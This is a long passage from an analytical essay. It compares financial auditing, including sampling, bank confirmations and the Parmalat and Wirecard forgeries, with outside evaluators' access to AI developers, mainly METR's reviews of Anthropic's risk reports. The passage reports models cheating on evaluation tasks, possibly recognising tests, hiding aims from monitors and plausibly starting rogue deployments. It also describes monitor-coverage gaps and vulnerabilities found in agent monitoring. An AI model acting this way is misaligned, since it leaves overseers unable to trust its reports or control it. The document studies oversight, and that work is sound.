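Suppose the developer gives the insurer's auditor a spreadsheet of every agent session in the last 90 days, with a column for whether the agent deleted anything. The auditor can test its accuracy by comparing some rows with the raw logs. That comparison can't reveal a session missing from the spreadsheet, so to test completeness the auditor needs sessions known from another source. The spreadsheet also isn't precise enough if "yes" can mean either a temporary file or a live database.

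To test the controls, the auditor would find out who can edit the logs, whether edits leave a trace, and whether engineers can switch logging off. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI developers set up internal audit departments to do this kind of work and report to the board, as listed companies commonly do. They found that outside checks on developers mostly cover narrow technical matters, and they found little evidence that outsiders examine the organizations' controls more widely. An internal auditor's report would help, but an outside auditor would still have to treat it as evidence from the developer under examination.

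One of the recent American amendments covers outside evidence that reaches the auditor through the company. If a company forwards a bank's electronic statement, the auditor must learn how the company received and stored it, then test either the statement for changes or the controls that should prevent them. The same precaution makes sense when a developer forwards the host's list of requests, because the developer could have removed lines before sending it.

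When the company hires an expert, the auditor must also consider whether the company can influence the expert's judgment, for example through fees, and must test the data the company gave the expert. By this standard, if an AI developer pays a laboratory and supplies it with transcripts, a favorable report from that laboratory is partly the developer's own evidence.

### Three hundred clean transcripts

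An incomplete list can spoil a test even if the auditor makes no other mistake. Statisticians call the list from which someone draws a sample the sampling frame. Suppose an auditor draws 300 transcripts at random from the developer's list, reads them all and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean sample would be about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean transcripts gives approximately the same limit.

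This result applies only to transcripts on the list. Suppose the developer left 5% of all transcripts off it. At worst, as with the replaced ChatGPT conversations, every missing transcript contains a failure, and the upper bound for all transcripts is

0.95 × 1% + 5% ≈ 6%.

A larger sample hardly helps:

| Clean transcripts in the sample | Upper bound for the list | Upper bound for all transcripts if 5% are missing |
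|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The auditor would do better to look for the missing transcripts. If the share missing falls from 5% to 0.5%, the overall bound falls to about 1.5% with only the original 300 transcripts.

To check for omissions, the auditor could run 300 sessions through ordinary customer accounts and look for them on the developer's list. If all 300 are there, the share missing is probably below 1% too, and the overall bound is about 2%. Confidence in that bound drops to about 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. The method also assumes that omissions don't depend on a session's content. A developer that removed only the failures would leave the auditor's harmless sessions in place, so some of the planted sessions should give the agent a chance to fail, perhaps by deleting a dummy database.

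Auditors may select the largest payments, or anything that looks suspicious, instead of sampling at random. The PCAOB warns that they can't project results from such a selection to the remaining items. Similarly, an AI evaluator who reads only transcripts that mention deletion will probably find more failures, but can't use them to estimate how common failures are overall. Using software to check every available transcript eliminates sampling error, but still leaves out any transcripts that are missing.

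### Checks that depend less on the company

Auditors have several other ways to test a claim, and most of them have some counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Procedure | In a financial audit | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the finance director about an unusual payment | Ask engineers, or the model, why an agent acted as it did |
| Recalculation | Add up an invoice again | Work out a failure rate again from the individual test results |
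| Reperformance | Repeat the company's comparison of its ledger with its bank statements | Repeat the developer's tests on the same version of the model |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch the developer's staff run a test |
| Surprise check | Count the cash without notice | Test a public model through an ordinary customer account |
| Analytical procedure | Compare rental income with the number of apartments | Compare the number of logged sessions with customers' bills |
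| Tracing in both directions | Follow ledger entries back to invoices, and invoices forward to the ledger | Follow reported incidents back to logs, and complaints forward to the list of incidents |
| Confirmation | Ask the bank for the balance | Ask the host which commands it received |

Inquiry is the weakest of these. Under both sets of standards, answers from the company's staff aren't normally enough by themselves to support a conclusion. Observation provides stronger evidence, but only about the moment when it takes place, and the PCAOB notes that people may work differently when someone is watching. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

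Reperformance gives less exact results for AI than for accounts. Anyone who adds up the same invoice gets the same total, but a model's output varies from run to run. If a developer reports 12 failures in 300 runs, an auditor who repeats the test could easily get 8 or 17. The auditor can therefore detect a badly false figure, but not one that the developer has slightly improved.

Surprise checks may be easier for an AI evaluator than for a financial auditor. American auditing standards suggest unannounced cash counts as a response to fraud risk, and investment advisers who hold clients' money generally need a surprise examination each year, on a date the accountant chooses. The financial auditor still needs the company to let them in, whereas anyone can buy access to a public AI model and test it without telling the developer, though the terms of service may restrict this. But the evaluator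 can't test an unreleased model this way or see the developer's logs.

The direction in which an auditor traces records determines which errors the test can find. If an auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the invoices behind them, the test can expose invented entries but not omitted ones. To find unrecorded debts, the FRC suggests starting with suppliers' statements, unpaid invoices and payments made after the year's end. A developer has little reason to invent incidents, so an auditor checking its incident list should mostly work from complaints, refunds and the host's records of deletions to the list. For a list of passed safety tests, the auditor should start from the list, because the developer would gain by adding entries.

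Billing records can expose a gap in the logs. If customers paid for 10 million sessions and the developer's list contains 9.5 million, the auditor knows that 5% are missing. The bills come from the developer too, but customers have copies, and the payments went through a bank. The check doesn't work for free sessions, which don't appear in bills.

### Writing to the bank

Since 1939, American auditors have had to ask a company's customers directly what they owe it, a procedure called confirmation. The rule was a response to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, which had reported false inventories and customer debts that its auditors failed to detect (PCAOB, 2023). The PCAOB's *AS 2310* contains the current rules.

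The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends each request directly to the bank or customer, and receives the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor must ask the sender to reply again directly. A telephone call doesn't count as a reply. The auditor must also look for signs that someone has intercepted or altered the exchange, such as a response from an unexpected email address. If a technology provider carries the messages, the auditor must check whether the audited company could override the provider's controls.

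The wording of an auditor's confirmation request also affects how reliable the reply is. If the letter states a balance of $5 million, the bank may agree without checking. A blank form for the bank to fill in can therefore provide better evidence, though fewer recipients may answer it. Some requests ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong. The PCAOB doesn't accept these by themselves, because a missing reply may mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter.

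Auditors haven't always followed such rules. Under the previous standard, the PCAOB's inspectors found audits in which the company's staff had helped send or receive confirmations.

### Forged replies at Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion at Bank of America at the end of 2002. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint, summarized in its *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the account didn't exist and the bank confirmation was forged. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes a letter on the bank's stationery, dated 6 March 2003, that listed three accounts totaling about $4.7 billion. The employee whose signature appeared on the letter said she had never signed it. The bank said it had never received a confirmation request from the auditor, Grant Thornton,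 and it was unclear whether Grant Thornton had mailed the request or let Bonlat do so.

Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, recounts that the truth came out in December 2003, when Grant Thornton, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, asked the bank again and received a three-line fax in reply. Parmalat had made its false documents with a scanner, scissors and glue. But Parmalat executives testified that two senior people at Grant Thornton's Italian firm knew about the company's finances and had helped set up the fraud. If that testimony was true, better control over the mail would not have been enough.

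Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that an outside trustee held €1.9 billion for it in Asian escrow accounts. Between 2016 and 2018, Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from the company and the trustee to verify money at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2020) cites. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

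The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports the Munich court testimony of Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager. He said he had created false bank statements and balance confirmations in the name of the trustee, Citadelle, which then sent them to EY. By his account, the auditor received the confirmations from a third party, as the rules require, but the company being audited had written them.

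In 2020 EY's search for the money led to two banks in the Philippines. One of them, the Bank of the Philippine Islands, told EY that a document showing Wirecard funds there was "bogus", Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO* (2020) reports. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that went to another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation, but denied any part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). Caproasia's *Germany Court Orders Wirecard ex-CEO Markus Braun & 2 Executives to Pay* (2024) notes that in 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for breaches of duty in its Wirecard audits and barred it from taking on new audits of major companies for two years.

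### What the standard-setters changed

The American standard in force when Parmalat collapsed already required auditors to control requests and replies. The PCAOB proposed a replacement in 2010, but some commenters called it too prescriptive, and the board didn't adopt it. The board adopted a new standard only in 2023, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. To explain its new emphasis on cash, the PCAOB cited reports about Wirecard, although Wirecard's shares weren't registered in the United States.

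When a third party holds a company's cash, auditors must now either confirm the balance with that party or look it up directly in its records, for instance on a bank's secure website. They must also consider anything they know about the confirming party's motives and independence. These rules would probably have exposed Parmalat's forgery, since asking the bank directly eventually did. In Wirecard's case, an auditor who doubted the trustee would have gone to OCBC, but one who saw no reason for doubt could have accepted the trustee's letter even under the new rules.

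The IAASB's changes concern skepticism more generally. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) says that auditors must design their work so that it favors neither evidence that supports management nor evidence that contradicts it. The proposed ISA 500 would require them to "evaluate" the reliability of information, which they now only have to "consider". *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the qualities they would look at. The IAASB would also delete from another standard a phrase about accepting records as genuine, though auditors still wouldn't have to authenticate every document.

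### AI evaluators have no bank to ask

Confirmation works because a bank owes its customer the money in the account. If the bank's ledger is wrong, the bank may pay out too much or face a claim from the customer, so it has its own reasons to keep an accurate record.

The host of the deleted database comes closest to this. It records requests so that it can run its service and bill customers, so it could confirm the delete command, though not what led the agent to send it. The host may not be fully independent either. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and provide it with computing power. An auditor would have to consider that relationship, just as EY needed to consider Wirecard's relationship with its trustee.

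No outsider can confirm a claim such as "this model deletes data without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000". A bank balance exists before the auditor asks about it, but a failure rate depends on which tasks people give the model and what counts as a failure. Even the developer may not know the rate. An AI auditor has to estimate it from tests and logs, so they depend more on the developer than a financial auditor checking cash depends on the company.

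Customers could confirm individual incidents. But a developer's statement that it has received no complaints is no better as evidence than an unanswered audit letter that asks for a reply only if something is wrong. Customers may not have noticed a failure, or may not have known that the agent caused it.

### Signed statements and refusals

Near the end of an audit, the company's managers sign a letter of written representations to the auditor, typically confirming that they have handed over all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. The letter is useful because some facts, such as what managers intend to do with a building, may not be recorded anywhere else. It also makes it harder for a manager to claim a misunderstanding later. But it can't replace other evidence, because it comes from the people whose claims the auditor is testing, and a manager who had forged a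 bank confirmation would presumably sign the letter too.

An insurer's policy could require a developer to sign a statement about where it searched. That statement would have the same uses and weakness. A similar assurance from the AI system would be even weaker evidence, because the system faces no penalty if the assurance is false.

American law also penalizes deceiving financial auditors. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a listed company's officers and directors to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. It also covers anyone acting under their direction. When the SEC adopted its rule under this section in 2003, it gave the example of customers or suppliers who send the auditor false confirmations at an executive's request. Section 303 applies only to audits of financial statements, so a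 developer that misled an AI evaluator would not break it.

Sometimes a company refuses to sign the letter or won't let the auditor contact a bank. The FRC points out that a refusal to give a representation is itself evidence. A restriction that stops the auditor from getting necessary evidence is called a scope limitation. The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one, the opinion depends on how much the gap could matter:

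- If the possible effect is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part.
- If the effect could be both material and widespread, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion at all.
- If management imposed the restriction and won't lift it, the auditor may withdraw from the audit where the law allows.

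None of these is a finding that the accounts are false. An auditor who has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously and pervasively wrong gives an adverse opinion.

The same distinctions would suit AI evaluation. If a developer withheld only its business customers' sessions, the evaluator could report on the rest and state which sessions were missing. If the developer had chosen every transcript and refused access to the full list, the evaluator should give no opinion on how often the agent fails. Many evaluators would be tempted to publish a failure rate anyway, with a caveat that readers might overlook.

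A financial auditor can seriously harm a company by refusing to give an opinion on its accounts. A listed American company can't meet its reporting duties if its auditor disclaims an opinion. Deloitte, Parmalat's main auditor, declined to certify the company's accounts in October 2003, which Storelli says eventually led to the discovery of the fraud. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY couldn't obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, and four days later its board said the money probably didn't exist, according to BTW Media. Wirecard was insolvent before the end of the month. An AI developer can usually release a model without any outside opinion, so an evaluator who declines to give one has much less power over the developer.

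## What AI developers let outside evaluators see and publish

An outside evaluator works under whatever terms it can negotiate with the developer. The terms given to METR are the best documented. METR is the nonprofit Anthropic was collecting transcripts for when Anthropic came across the fourth break-in. METR's reviews usually describe what the company supplied, what it could remove before publication, and how far the conclusions depend on material that readers can't see. Most of the reviews concern Anthropic, which agreed to them, so they provide little evidence about developers that would refuse.

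### A checklist and one interview

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the complete text of the report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from its tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model was below a danger threshold for autonomy.

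METR's own evidence was mainly earlier estimates of how long a software task these models could complete. It considered testing the monitors that Anthropic uses to catch misbehavior, but the examples of bad behavior it had collected didn't match what the monitors were designed to detect. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each new model.

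METR therefore relied heavily on questions. It sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its assessment. One was that no training had silently reduced an ability relevant to the danger thresholds. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR asked the company to let employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

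Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning without giving it up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A request for existing documents might not have uncovered this, since the company apparently hadn't known it.

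METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. This is weak support for the company's answers, because one employee can contradict only the answers they know about.

Anthropic chose what to redact from its public report and asked METR to comment on its choices. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest outweighed them, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also published a summary of some redacted information about the differences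 between its models.

METR submitted its review to Anthropic before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about whether the model could pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could read.

### Five missing passages

METR received Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says that Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

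Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the redactions. METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR thought it should also have cited the company's own security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public much, except that part of one could have been published with little harm.

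METR judged only passages that Anthropic had written and then removed. It did not review whether Anthropic should have included information it supplied only in private messages, some of which mattered. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human review of that 4% found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Anthropic also admitted problems with the method of an experiment on how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reassured METR, but the admission also made METR expect more unnoticed problems in the other experiments.

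METR had some evidence of its own this time. While measuring the length of tasks the models could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its test setup and how it checked for cheating. But Anthropic hadn't selected these runs, and METR used them to argue that the company's own assessment might have missed other misbehavior.

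METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. If Anthropic monitors a random tenth of sessions, even a perfect monitor has only a 10% chance of catching something that happens once. The same misbehavior would have to occur in seven sessions before the chance of catching it at least once exceeded half:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

At that coverage, a statement that the monitor found no serious incidents says little about rare ones.

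Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto the whole review. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred. It reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. Anthropic had revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, so METR published two reviews, one of each version. METR recommends the review of the original. It dropped two significant and six minor criticisms from its review of the revised version.

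METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad aims from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

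Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially AI research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this that the results were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

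Five of them had originally answered otherwise. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers, and METR wrote in its March review of the sabotage report that all five had changed their minds.

Anthropic later gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR had therefore published a mistake about the survey, which it discovered only after asking for the material behind the summary. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

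One answer out of 16 wouldn't have changed the conclusion. METR's other criticisms of the survey were more serious:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at almost zero.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure in those conversations could only lower the estimate.
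- The survey told employees that it would help decide whether the model fell under stricter safety rules. It also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have suggested the expected answer.

The report summarized the internal evidence and left out the details, so Anthropic had made no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR didn't judge whether leaving out the details was appropriate. Anthropic again had a right of veto but made no redactions to the review.

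METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But it also had its own test results, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Neither kind of evidence would exist for a model that Anthropic used only internally and didn't let METR test.

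### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had more room to run its own tests in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR (2026) lists among its sources six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

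METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information could appear in the joint public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down. It disclosed that companies could redact or anonymize information about themselves, and that it mentioned this only where it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It also said that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided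 inviting comparisons between the companies.

Any company could also have left the pilot without METR telling anyone. Because of this "silent exit" option, readers can't draw the inference from silence that they draw in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. If a fifth developer had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names as if METR had never approached it. METR offered the option because it depends on good relations with the companies, and a stricter pilot might have had fewer participants. Announcing the participants before anyone saw results would have made a later withdrawal visible.

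### The evidence behind "twice as fast"

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

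The material Anthropic shared with METR included training metrics, computing power by type of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Brinsa also reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them.

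METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The evaluators had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and they included a table of what they could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

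METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

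A reader can therefore check that some acceleration is likely and that a doubling fits the scores, but the cause is much harder to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and the rest of the argument for faster future progress depends largely on that figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

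### A private estimate close to two

While at Anthropic, METR also compared the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

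The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

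Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than two and the company suspected that even this figure was too high. But "not yet" would have led readers to think Anthropic was fairly sure, when privately it thought the opposite plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

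### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

Withholding evidence from the public has different consequences from withholding it from the evaluator. Suppose the insurer's auditor reads the complete log of the deleted database, and the developer blacks out half of it in the published findings. Readers have to trust the auditor's judgment, but the auditor based that judgment on the whole log. If the developer instead withholds half the log from the auditor, the findings may be wrong even if the auditor is honest and skillful, and publishing everything the auditor saw wouldn't correct them.

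Anthropic's August report is an example of the first problem. The public didn't have the private estimate, but METR did and could object to the wording. The second problem occurred in the 2026 assessment of acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so it had no finding to publish or have redacted. METR did disclose the cancellation. If it had reported only redactions, readers would have thought it had seen everything it planned to see.

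Redactions can also mislead readers about a conclusion that the developer leaves intact. In this review, they hid the evidence METR found most informative, so the case for rapid acceleration may look weaker to the public than it did to METR. In another review, a developer might remove details that make its safeguards look poor. Readers can't tell which way the redactions skew the evidence unless the evaluator is free to explain this, as METR partly was.

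Relying on an evaluator's judgment is more reasonable when experts would all interpret the evidence the same way. If a bank confirms a balance to an auditor, another auditor is unlikely to interpret the letter differently. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before the assessment came out, that the field can't develop safety standards if it must depend on opaque judgment. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need the evidence to find out which methods work.

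A second reader with no stake in the first reader's conclusion would help, and the evidence could stay confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could force the company to hand over the unredacted assessment. Two evaluators who read the same confidential files could also publish their conclusions separately, so the public would at least learn whether the evaluators disagreed.

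### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as documents, because someone inside the company has to tell them that a record exists or that a summary is misleading. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, partly in connection with this kind of communication. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

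OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

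Outsiders can't tell who is right because they don't have the messages or the policies. A company can have good reasons to control which files it shares, even with an evaluator it invited. But the remaining employees may become more cautious whether or not OpenAI treated their colleagues fairly. An engineer who isn't sure they're allowed to tell METR about a second set of logs will probably say nothing, and METR will never learn that it missed something.

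Clear written rules would protect both sides better than trust. Anthropic took a modest step toward this in METR's 2025 review by allowing METR to contact employees privately. An agreement could also specify the channel for such conversations, list the few subjects employees may not discuss, and protect employees from discipline for answering the evaluator's questions within those limits.

### How much access is enough

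The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. At the first, the evaluator can only prompt the model and read its answers, and receives minimal information about it. The second adds partial access to how the model produces its answers, along with substantial information. At the third, the evaluator can examine the model's internals and receives comprehensive information. They treat testing time separately, since even an evaluator with excellent access may learn little in three days.

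METR's access in the four-company pilot would probably fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, because it included the models' unedited reasoning and a good deal of internal information. In its 2026 assessment at Anthropic, METR had far more information but, according to Brinsa, couldn't send any prompts to the unreleased models. A single scale doesn't show such differences, so a published review should describe access to the model separately from access to information.

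Evaluators have also tested a developer's safeguards from inside. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks probing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. A right to repeat the test would be more useful here than documents about the fixes.

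None of the three access levels would help an evaluator who doesn't know that a model exists. Brundage and colleagues address this larger problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that could withstand deception. METR's reviews are much nearer the bottom of this scale than the top. METR has found errors in what Anthropic supplied, but it mostly relied on the company to list its models, choose which requests to grant and report its own test scores.

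An auditor could look for an undisclosed system by accounting for the developer's computing power. Suppose data center invoices show that a developer had 1,000 units of computing in a quarter. Its records assign 550 to training its declared models, 300 to serving customers and 120 to experiments, which leaves 30 unexplained. If training a leading model from scratch takes 100 units, the developer can't have done so with the unexplained 30. But it could have used 20 of them to train a declared model further, perhaps giving it far more dangerous abilities. The auditor would also have to check what the 120 units were used for, since the developer chose to label them "experiments".

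This kind of accounting requires invoices, records of which jobs ran on which machines, and someone who can read them. It is expensive for both sides. The check of computing power that Anthropic canceled had a different purpose but would have used some of the same records.

### Trade secrets and the choice of evidence

Developers have real reasons to limit what they release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users and that other details, such as how the company trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying the details could also show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing details that speed up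 AI development would fit poorly with the purpose of a safety review. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Outside evaluators can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but a developer would reasonably hesitate to send its training secrets to an organization that had been attacked twice in three months.

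On-site access reduces this risk. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the resulting risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions. Days later METR published a much lighter review under the older terms. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote but made no redactions.

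Employee-like access matters mainly because it lets evaluators find evidence that nobody thought to offer. Suppose a developer has run 200 internal experiments, and ten of them reveal a serious problem. An evaluator who requests 30 at random has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. But if the developer cites confidentiality to refuse any request for those ten, the evaluator has no chance of seeing them. On average, the developer would refuse only one or two of the 30 requests, so it would seem very cooperative to the evaluator.

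Even honest developers will decline some requests for files, so an evaluator can't tell from a refusal what the file contains. It can publish the number of refusals and the reasons given, and ask for someone else to inspect a refused file in confidence. If it can do neither, it should limit its conclusion, as a financial auditor does after a scope limitation.

The need for secrecy is therefore a much better reason to restrict publication, or to make the evaluator read files on the premises, than to let the developer choose the files. But METR can't insist on its conditions, because a developer that dislikes them can invite another evaluator or none at all. METR also acknowledged in the 2026 assessment that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

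## When the AI system writes the record or recognises the test

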